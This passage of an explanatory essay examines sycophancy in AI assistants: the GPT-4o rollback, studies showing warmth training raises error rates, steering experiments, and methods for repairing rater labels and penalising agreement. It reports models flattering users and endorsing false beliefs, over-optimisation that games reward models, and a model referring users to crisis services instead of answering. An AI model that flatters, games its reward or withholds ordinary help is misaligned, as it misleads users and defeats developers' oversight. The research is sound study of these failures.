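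We know about this warning only because the launch went badly, so it's easy to judge OpenAI too harshly. According to Lambert, strange-feeling models are common, and outsiders don't know how often testers have felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 23% chance of a serious flaw, up from 10%. Most such warnings would be false alarms, and a company that always acted on them would hold back many good updates.

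But good A/B results shouldn't have reduced that 23%. If users like a flattering model at least as much as a sound one, it will do at least as well in an A/B test. A dedicated sycophancy test could have distinguished the two. If the flaw were sycophancy and the test was right 90% of the time, a failed test would raise the chance of a flaw from 23% to 73%, and a pass would reduce it to 3%. With numbers like these, the best response to a vague warning is to delay long enough to find out what it is about, rather than obey it or override it because of other metrics.

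### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing ...". It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and describe known limitations when it announced an update. Under the first of these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April release, though the rule sets no threshold for how much unease is enough.

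Within three months, OpenAI was scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. If the training reward and the tests defined sycophancy similarly, these results may overstate how much flattery in general declined. OpenAI also continued to learn from users. The component that decides which version of GPT-5 should handle a request learned continuously from signals such as how often people preferred an answer or switched models.

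Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. It isn't clear from their complaint whether they missed the flattery or a kind of support that had been good for them. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

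### Would a longer view help?

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working to measure ChatGPT's long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. The company also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find the product useful.

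Return visits are at least harder to earn with a single pleasant sentence. But the flattering version of GPT-4o had also done well on daily returns, and a more recent experiment suggests that this was not a coincidence. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on records from Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support. The model predicted 39 things a user might do after an answer, such as agreeing, complaining, reporting an insight or coming back within some number of days. The researchers could then choose answers using any mixture of these predictions and test them in conversations with a simulated user. A separate model estimated whether the user would return.

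Choosing answers only for how likely they were to make people agree achieved 95% of the improvement in predicted returns that the researchers got from their best-balanced mixture of 26 signals. However, when they rewarded signals of a good relationship, such as agreement, the simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues believe that the users were confiding less rather than feeling better. When the researchers rewarded only long messages, users wrote more but showed more distress and tended to go over their troubles repeatedly.

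Rewarding predicted returns directly achieved less than half as much as the mixture. Whether a user returns days later depends on so many things that it hardly helps distinguish one possible answer from another. This is a practical reason developers go back to immediate reactions even when they care about the long term.

The mixture raised predicted returns without increasing distress, and a model trained on it brought more people back in a live test. But most of these comparisons used simulated users, all the researchers work for Slingshot or were at Cambridge, and the live test didn't measure whether anyone's symptoms improved. Training also had unintended effects. For example, the mixture rewarded agreement, yet users agreed less with several of the trained models. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether those models flattered people less or got on with them less well.

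A second team at Meta gave clicks a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written comments and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions were noisy even after extensive filtering, so the main reward came from trained raters who compared pairs of answers. Only the predictors of thumbs-up and continued conversation were reliable enough to use, and only to help select examples for the model to imitate. The team considers it an open question how to use such signals as a reward in reinforcement learning.

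Raters' comparisons didn't prevent over-optimisation either. A reward model trained on conversations with real users scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. Another, trained on internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12, usage fell by 2.9%. The version also used far more emojis than earlier ones. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign, but its final measure of success is still how much people chat, which flattery could increase.

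### When users say what is wrong

Users also react in words. Someone who types "you've left out the rent" tells the assistant what to correct, which a thumbs-down does not. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such reactions in two public conversation collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. In the 108 conversations they labelled by hand, most of the users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

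Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Some users congratulated the model for answering when it should have refused, in some cases to encourage it to go further. A developer who rewards every praised answer will therefore reward some that the model should not have given.

Liu and colleagues then compared two ways of learning from these messages. The first used only whether a message was praise or complaint, training a model to imitate answers that were praised and avoid those that drew complaints. This is close to training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results were mixed. After learning from the LMSYS conversations, one small model, Vicuna, still scored 6.09 on a set of short test questions, and its score on harder, real-life requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Another, Mistral, improved on both after learning from WildChat.

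The second way used the content of the complaints. GPT-4o-mini saw each complaint and rewrote the unsatisfactory answer, and the small models learned from the rewrites. For comparison, other copies learned from answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. Using the complaint helped in three of four comparisons on the short questions but hurt in all four on the harder ones. In the worst case, the score was 31.8 instead of 51.7. The harder requests were usually detailed and clear, and the researchers suspect that training on complaints had taught the models to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following instructions.

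*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is better than such results suggest. One problem is that many complaints apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't wrong, and an assistant shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan pasta. A language model judged that 47.9% of the collected complaints would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and a person who checked a sample of these judgments agreed with 86% of them.

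The researchers also tested whether such feedback helps a model repair an answer. They planted errors in good answers so that there was something to repair. In one, they changed a command to delete inactive users from a database into a command to delete all users. A strong model fixed 86.3% of the errors when asked only to improve the answer, and 95.6% when given a user's complaint. A weaker model's success rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. With complaints from real conversations, the strong model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the weak one's from 26% to 53%. The comparison on real conversations slightly favours feedback, because the researchers counted an answer as fixed if it addressed the user's complaint, and the model saw that complaint in only one of the two conditions.

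A second language model, used as a judge, often missed the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that the strong model had fixed only with the help of feedback, and had the judge choose the better of the two revised answers. It picked the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. On real conversations the figure was 34%, but that number is less reliable, because a person who checked whether those answers had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts (κ of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). The researchers think that models struggle to recognise corrections they couldn't have made themselves, and so reward general changes in style. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that users' complaints were useless when they had led to the right answer.

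## Whether a warmer tone costs accuracy

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered users and gave bad advice. A more careful developer might reward only the warm tone, hoping for an assistant that writes answer C, which is as warm as A but still points out the cost error. This works only if a model can become warmer without its answers getting worse. Otherwise, raters who like warmth could make an assistant less accurate even if they never preferred a wrong answer.

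### Training models on warmer answers

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the tone of a model's training examples. They started with 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT from ShareGPT, a public collection, spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. GPT-4o rewrote all 3,667 answers to sound warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language, under instructions to preserve each answer's exact meaning, content and factual accuracy.

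The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen, and GPT-4o itself. After two passes through the examples, the models' answers were much warmer. The researchers measured warmth by calculating whether a text was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" than "The stranger said", and human raters also found the new answers warmer.

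The models answered questions in their own words. Warmth training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge (TriviaQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories (Disinfo), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 8.6 on medicine (MedQA). The average increase was 7.4 points. The original models had been wrong 4–35% of the time, depending on the task, so errors rose by about 60% on average relative to each task's original rate. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and can only describe particular models and conditions.

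The Oxford Internet Institute's summary for general readers, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models say that this doesn't work, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings, situation or beliefs to the questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

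| What the message added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate calculation, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells them they are right.

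The nervous user with the business plan similarly has a strong feeling and a mistaken belief about the costs. But these tests used questions with known answers, and advice is harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models also affirm people too readily when giving personal advice.

### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone. But the warm models did about as well as the originals on multiple-choice knowledge questions and mathematics problems, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge questions.

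Length didn't explain the errors either. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 7.0 points to the error rate.

The most informative control trained three of the models (Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o) on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 lower, and the cold models were significantly more accurate than the warm ones in 79% of the conditions tested. So training on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

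Instructing the three models to be warm, without any training, also tended to increase errors, though by less and not on every task. When the user stated a false belief, the increase reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. An instruction doesn't change a model's parameters, so damage from training can't explain these added errors.

The cold models aren't a neutral control, because directness may itself improve accuracy, in which case comparing warm models with cold ones exaggerates how much warmth reduces it. Cold training also required a lower learning rate than warm training for GPT-4o, so its two versions differ in more than their training examples. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, included the cold control for only two models. The published version added the third and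 softened the title to say that warmth "can" reduce accuracy.

The rewriting may also have changed more than the tone. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, a small sample given how hard it is to change tone without changing substance. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) asked much newer models to answer 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm, while keeping the substance fixed. Another model checked the answers and found that 9.8% failed at least one requirement. In the worst early batch, 26% failed. Answers that fell short on the facts had usually left something out. If GPT-4o dropped corrections and caveats more often when it made an answer warmer, the Oxford models would have learned to leave them out, which is different from learning to be kind.

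The study trained its models to imitate example answers, without a reward model to score them, so it doesn't show what happens when raters reward warmth. In preference training, a reward for warmth competes with whatever the reward model has learned about correctness, so accuracy could fall less than it did in the study. It could also fall more, because strong optimisation can push a trait much further than imitation does. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones might stay accurate after the same training.

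### The missing comparison

Training on the original answers would be a more neutral control than training on cold rewrites. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset at a larger scale (15,870 conversations) and used it to train three small models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One copy of each model learned from the original answers, another from warm rewrites, and a third from rewrites whose tone suited the topic. The scores below, averaged over the three models, come from three tests that the Oxford team also used.

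| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |

The models lost about 6 points on average whether they learned from the original answers or the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions, and conclude that warmth isn't the root cause.

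This objection is strong for small models. The small Llama was the only model both teams trained. It was also the one model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment, and it had no cold version for comparison, so its errors may well have come from fine-tuning itself. The objection is weaker for the three larger models, which learned from the cold answers without a consistent loss of accuracy.

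The reply also tested warmth where it was least likely to do harm. Its versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice, and the Oxford models had mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions too. A model that only has to pick an option cannot soften a correction. In the sycophancy test, the three models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time before any training, so training could hardly make them more sycophantic.

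Shi and colleagues also found that warmth can lower accuracy in ways a data mismatch can't explain. When they gave GPT-4o mini the Oxford team's instruction to be warm, without any training, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. When they asked for warmth only in response to emotional content and directness on factual matters, it did better on TriviaQA than with any other instruction they tried. The Oxford instruction raised a small Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged it to reason in steps, but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

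They also tried reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy, which is closer to training on feedback from raters who like warmth. The model became more empathetic, but it recalled fewer facts and contradicted its own stated beliefs more often. The reward also included a term for general answer quality, which evidently wasn't enough to protect accuracy. This was a single training run on one small model.

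### Does agreement come with the manner?

Ibrahim and colleagues had a reason to expect a warmer tone to reduce accuracy. People often soften bad news or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so the human writing that models learn from probably contains more warm text that avoids contradicting anyone than text that is both warm and blunt. A model that learns to write more warmly may therefore also avoid contradicting people more often. This resembles the problem of the reward model that can't separate raters' preference for warmth from their preference for correctness, except that here warmth and avoiding contradiction would be linked before raters had judged any answers.

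They also mention that raters may have created the link by choosing warm answers over correct ones in earlier preference training. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations because it started with finished assistants rather than models that had only been pretrained on text.

If warmth and agreement are linked, the link should be visible inside the models. Researchers can look for it with a method called steering. They record a model's internal activity while it processes answers with and without a trait, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and pushing the activity along it should strengthen or weaken the trait. Ogasawara and colleagues found such directions for warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2, a model from 2023, and the two were similar. They then gave the model pairs of answers and counted how often it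 favoured the sycophantic or the warm one.

| Steering | Favoured the sycophantic answer | Favoured the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, by the usual method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, after separating the two directions | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth didn't make the model more sycophantic, contrary to what the Oxford hypothesis would suggest. But this was a weak test, because the model was already very sycophantic and became only slightly warmer. Reducing sycophancy had a much clearer effect on warmth, more than halving the model's preference for warm answers. Mathematically separating the warmth and sycophancy directions, so that a push along one doesn't also move the model along the other, recovered only some of the lost warmth.

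Other parts of a friendly manner, such as praise, seem easier to change without affecting accuracy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with a user's mistake, agreement with a correct claim, and praise such as "You are fantastic". The models they studied represented the two kinds of agreement almost identically early in processing, but differently later on. Praise had a separate direction throughout. The researchers could make a model praise users more without making it agree with users' mistakes. Their main tests used simple arithmetic and facts, and a model can be warm without praising anyone, so the results don't settle whether warmth as a whole reduces accuracy.

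Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered models towards whole roles. Steering Gemma 2 towards "Skeptic" reduced how often it sided with the user's opinion by 9.6 percentage points. Steering it towards "Peacekeeper", "Pacifist" or "Collaborator" hardly increased agreement, although agreement started at about 60% and had room to rise. A model can apparently take on a role that values harmony without flattering users more.

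The link is more common when a model plays a character with a described personality. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models. In one of the others, GPT-OSS 20B, they were less sycophantic. But being "agreeable" means tending to go along with others, so a model that plays the part well will agree more.

The most direct support for the idea that human conversation is to blame comes from *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* by Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), a team that also included Ibrahim. They asked models to guess what a user wanted. For questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses. The researchers then found the internal signals that went with such guesses. Strengthening the signal for the assumption that the user wanted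 emotional support made the answers more sycophantic. That may be why sad messages lowered accuracy so much in the Oxford experiment, because a sad message suggests that the user wants comfort, and in human conversation comforting someone often means agreeing with them.

### When warmth is the better answer

The same researchers found that people expect more objective and informative answers from an AI than from another person, even when the question is the same. A model trained on conversations between people will therefore tend to offer more comfort than its users want.

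An assistant that guards against flattery can fail people who come for comfort. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 conversations where the risk was sycophancy and 110 where the user deserved validation. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of the eight failed to validate a deserving user in at most 5.5% of cases.

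Telling the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic. But across the whole set of conversations, seven became significantly more likely to withhold validation the user deserved, and about half of the new failures were severe. On part of the test, the researchers tried instructions that explicitly allowed warmth, but two of four models still withheld validation more often. Similarly, when Ogasawara and colleagues reduced sycophancy in a much older model, it also became somewhat less kind.

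Responding to distress can also make a model less helpful. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate statements to ordinary test questions. On medical reasoning, the small Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to a crisis service instead of answering. But on a test of whether models stand by their own beliefs under pressure, the models became more honest when the user was emotional, and desperate messages helped the Llama models most.

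These studies measure what people expect, or how well an answer meets a grader's idea of good support. They don't follow people to see whether a warm answer left them better off. Slingshot AI's experiments suggested that a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of a helpful one. The best argument for warmth is still the modest one that a nervous person may take in a correction better if it is given kindly. Researchers could easily test this by asking people a week later whether they had fixed the costs.

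### Is the cost inherent?

An answer can be both warm and correct. In 503 of Ogasawara and colleagues' prompts, a correct answer had to contradict what the user believed. The model that checked the answers flagged none as endorsing the mistake, even among the very warm ones. An answer like C is easy enough to write, but it is hard to get a model to write such answers reliably.

Shi and colleagues came closer to this by choosing their training data more carefully. They collected 4,803 examples from sources that matched the skills they planned to test, and had GPT-4o write warm answers to all of them. After training on these, the three small models lost less than one point on average on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, compared with about 6 points before. Some of this improvement probably came from practice, since the examples resembled the test questions. The training also had less effect on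 the models' answers to mental health questions. The warm ShareGPT answers had raised the Llama model's counselling score from 3.47 to 4.28, while the new ones raised it only to 3.61.

The warm versions also became less honest. Their scores fell by 9 to 23 points on the test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, although their factual knowledge barely declined. This is consistent with warmth making a model less likely to contradict people rather than less knowledgeable, though the test has only 125 questions. Models that learned to be warm about emotional matters, firm with mistaken users and direct about mathematics did better. Their honesty scores fell by 6 and 8 points in two cases and rose by 20 in the third.

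In August 2025, after users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer by adding small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to the announcement quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, but it gave no figures and did not mention accuracy. It also described the change as subtle, so any effect on accuracy may have been small.

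The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from what models have learned from people and from raters, though it isn't easy to remove. It occurs when a developer asks for warmth everywhere, but is smaller when the training examples show where warmth belongs. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Ogasawara and colleagues' warm corrections might serve the same purpose, but so far they have used them only for steering. Someone could fine-tune a model on these corrections and repeat the Oxford tests with sad users who hold false beliefs. If the warm model still agreed with those beliefs more than the original did, better examples alone wouldn't be enough, and developers would have to penalise the agreement directly.

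## Ways to get a clearer signal from raters

Developers apply a penalty on agreement after raters have chosen and a reward model has learned from their choices. They can also intervene earlier. They can ask raters for more than a choice, correct the labels before training, or have another model make some of the judgments.

In the business plan example, it would help to know why a rater chose A over B. If the rater wanted warmth, answer C would have pleased them at least as much. If the rater missed the cost error, the label is a mistake. But a remedy can do harm by discarding the judgment of a rater who rightly thinks an answer "feels off" but can't say why.

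### Asking raters for their reasons

The simplest addition is a text box where raters can explain their choices. A rater who picks A might write "it feels so kind", which suggests they valued warmth, or "it tells me what to do next", which suggests they valued practical guidance. But some raters in Wu's experiment fluently explained choices they had never made, so developers have reason to distrust these explanations.

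The explanations that Movva and colleagues checked are more encouraging. 60.4% mentioned a feature that the researchers had independently found to differ between the two answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. The rarest feature matched 32 of the 5,000 explanations, and the most common matched 866.

A rater's stated reason would often match the chosen answer even if the rater invented it, because people make up reasons by looking at the answer in front of them. A stricter test than checking for a match would be to use the stated reason to predict the rater's later choices. Someone who says they chose A for its warmth should also choose the warmer answer in pairs where nothing else differs.

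Asking for reasons may also change what people prefer. Wu cites experiments in which people were led to defend a face they hadn't chosen as if they had, and then preferred that face in later choices. In other experiments, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. A rater who has just written three sentences praising an answer's kindness might favour kind answers more afterwards, though nobody has shown this for preference labels.

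Wu suggests asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. For the business plan, a rater might write "finds mistakes, doesn't discourage me" before reading either answer, and would then have a reason to check the costs. Wu didn't test this. Stating criteria first should reduce invented reasons, since raters haven't yet made a choice to defend, but they can only list criteria they think of in advance.

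### Separate scores and named features

Developers could instead ask for one score for tone and another for correctness. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 5 and give these scores:

| Answer | Tone | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A (warm, misses the error) | 5 | 2 |
| B (cool, points out the error) | 2 | 4 |
| C (warm, points out the error) | 5 | 4 |

C ranks above A and B as long as both scores have some weight. To rank A against B, the developer has to choose the weights, and B ranks higher if correctness gets more than 60% of the total weight. Because the developer makes that choice, raters no longer have to guess how much the developer values reassurance.

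But the two scores may not be independent. If A's warm tone leads raters to give it a 3 for correctness, the weight on correctness needed for B to win rises from 60% to 75%. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo similarly found that raters asked to mark factual errors noticed too few of them in assertive answers.

A rubric splits the judgment further into a written list of criteria. It works best when each criterion describes something a rater can see. In Kumar and colleagues' study of emotional support, experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice but poorly on whether it communicated understanding. "Does the answer mention that the plan leaves out rent?" is a good criterion because a rater can check the text for it, and the answer's warmth has little influence on the result. However, someone has to notice the missing rent before writing that criterion, and every other prompt requires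 the same kind of work.

Raters can also name the features that mattered to them. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked 36 people to compare mushrooms that each had six features, such as colour, smell and weight. A third of the participants only chose the better mushroom, a third also compared the two on every feature, and a third also described which features were important. The researchers assumed that any feature a person left out of the description was irrelevant, and created extra training pairs by swapping those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same winner.

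Reward models trained on these enriched answers became accurate after fewer comparisons, especially when only one or a few features mattered. People who wrote descriptions weren't significantly slower or more frustrated than those who only chose. But with 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

The mushroom task avoids the main difficulty with vague feedback. The researchers taught participants a formula for tastiness, so participants knew exactly why one mushroom was better. A rater who finds A supportive may not know why they prefer it, and the swapping rule can then treat something they overlooked as something they don't care about. Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time and mention only its warmth. The rule treats the cost error as irrelevant and swaps that feature, creating pairs in which C beats a cool answer that misses the error. C should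 win these pairs, but if it also wins 75% of the time, the only weights that fit both sets are 1.1 for warmth and 0 for correctness. The reward model then learns to ignore cost errors that the raters may simply not have seen.

Peng and colleagues also point out that features are harder to swap in text than in mushrooms. A developer who wants C needs someone to write it.

### Letting raters discuss the answers

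A rater who missed the cost error might change their mind if another rater pointed it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model, a task where good judgment is especially hard to put into words. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

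The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so two partners who had merely persuaded each other would not have raised the figure. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% after, but the second figure counts only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The increase therefore doesn't show the effect of discussion alone.

Transcripts of the discussions showed that some researchers really disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct misreadings and leave real disagreements in place, as a developer would want for the business plan. But it takes several people's time to judge one set of answers, and a confident rater may talk a hesitant one out of a correct impression.

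### Repairing labels that already exist

Developers often inherit datasets whose raters they can't question, but they can still look for groups of labels that conflict with what they want the assistant to do. Movva and colleagues found that visitors to LMArena strongly preferred answers that complied with toxic requests to refusals. The researchers took the pairs whose answers differed most in this way, swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the result.

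With the original labels, the model got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models on which guessing gets 25%. A score that far below chance means the model had learned to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. After the swaps, which required no new labels, it got 46.2% right, so it was still wrong on most of the safety questions. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

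The same swaps changed the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's scale, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

This repair worked because the researchers had a reason, independent of the votes, to think that the refusals were right. A developer could similarly look for pairs in which an encouraging answer beat one that pointed out a mistake, and swap their labels. But some of the losing answers will have "corrected" something that wasn't wrong, and swapping those labels would reward false criticism, so someone has to read the pairs first. Reading the data can also uncover simpler faults. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, that people found by looking through the data months after its release. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in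 nearly half of the examples.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added new labeled pairs instead of changing existing labels. They took pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature, such as jargon, had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to include it, and kept the original winner. If the winner were B and the loser were a cool answer that missed the cost error, adding warmth to the loser would produce something like A, and the new label would rank B above A. A dataset in which the warmer answer is always correct has no such comparisons, so adding them could help a reward model distinguish warmth from correctness.

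After further training on these examples, together with some ordinary pairs from LMArena, the reward models disagreed with the human majority less often on average (32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%). Their overall scores on an earlier version of RewardBench hardly changed. The average hides differences between the features:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
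| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The repair made results worse for the two features that reward models hadn't already favoured too much. Before the repair, the models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and lists about as often. The new examples always put the feature in the losing answer, so the models learned to give it lower scores.

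The same thing could happen to warmth. In the invented dataset from the section on reward models, the weights on warmth and correctness add up to 1.1. Suppose the new examples teach the reward model that B has a 95% chance of beating A. The weight on correctness must then be 2.9 higher than the weight on warmth, which makes them about 2.0 and −0.9. Warmth now lowers an answer's score, and B beats C 72% of the time. To avoid this, the developer would also need examples where warmth makes no difference or helps, such as pairs where C beats B.

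### Leaving harmless tastes to the user

Some disagreements don't need a single answer. If one person likes lists and another likes paragraphs, an assistant can give each of them what they prefer. Movva and colleagues tried to find out which preferences vary most between people. They gave each rater $a$ a separate weight for a feature, $\beta_a$, in the regression they had used before, and assumed that these weights follow a bell curve:

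$$\beta_a \sim N(\beta, \tau^2)$$

Here β is the average weight and τ measures how widely raters differ. In Community Alignment, τ was 0.42 for using paragraphs instead of lists and no higher than 0.22 for any other feature. The second-largest disagreement was also about format. Some raters who asked for a draft wanted finished prose, while others wanted an outline.

The researchers then personalised only the weight for paragraphs and lists. They estimated the average weight from the raters who had contributed least, then adjusted it for each of the others using one to 16 of that person's conversations. This improved predictions of the person's remaining choices by up to 1.1%. The gain was small but required very little data, particularly when the researchers picked conversations whose answers differed most in format.

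They expect that personalising everything at once would have predicted choices better. They personalised only the use of lists, which is comparatively harmless, because a model that adapts to all of a user's preferences may also learn to repeat the user's political opinions.

Adjusting warmth for each user is harmless only if the substance stays the same. One user could receive C and another B, and both would learn about the cost error. But if warmth and leaving out bad news usually occurred together in the data, the feature that a developer labels "warmth" would cover both. An assistant that adapted to it would hide mistakes from the users who most liked reassurance. A developer should test for this before personalising the feature, for example by checking whether the warmest answers still contain the corrections.

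### Penalising agreement

If the labels can't be repaired, developers can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops training from making an assistant agree more often with users who are wrong. For each such prompt, it subtracts a penalty $c$ from the score of every answer that agrees:

$$c = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\lambda}$ among the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. If every agreeing answer scores 0.12 points more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.12. If $m_0$ is already higher than $m_1$, the penalty is zero. The result is the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among those that agree no more often than the starting model.

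The penalty can be much larger than the average difference in scores. Suppose all the correcting answers score 0, as do nine in ten agreeing answers, but the remaining tenth are especially flattering and score 1. The average difference is only 0.1, but the penalty is 0.25 at a λ of 0.5 and 0.77 at a λ of 0.1. The penalty grows because a lower λ means stronger optimisation, which gives more weight to the few flattering answers.

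The guarantee also covers only how often the assistant agrees. In this example, training doesn't change the share of agreeing answers, but at a λ of 0.1, over 99.9% of them are now the especially flattering kind. The correction also doesn't reduce any sycophancy that the starting model already had.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This penalty keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Their analysis of the penalty is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

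To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. Both are hard to establish for the business plan, because the user never claims that the costs are right and A reassures the user without confirming the costs. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that users often imply their views, and that it is hard to tell neutrality from mild endorsement. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to exploit its mistakes. For example, it might stop telling users that their figures look right and instead not mention the figures.

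### Letting people edit what the model has inferred

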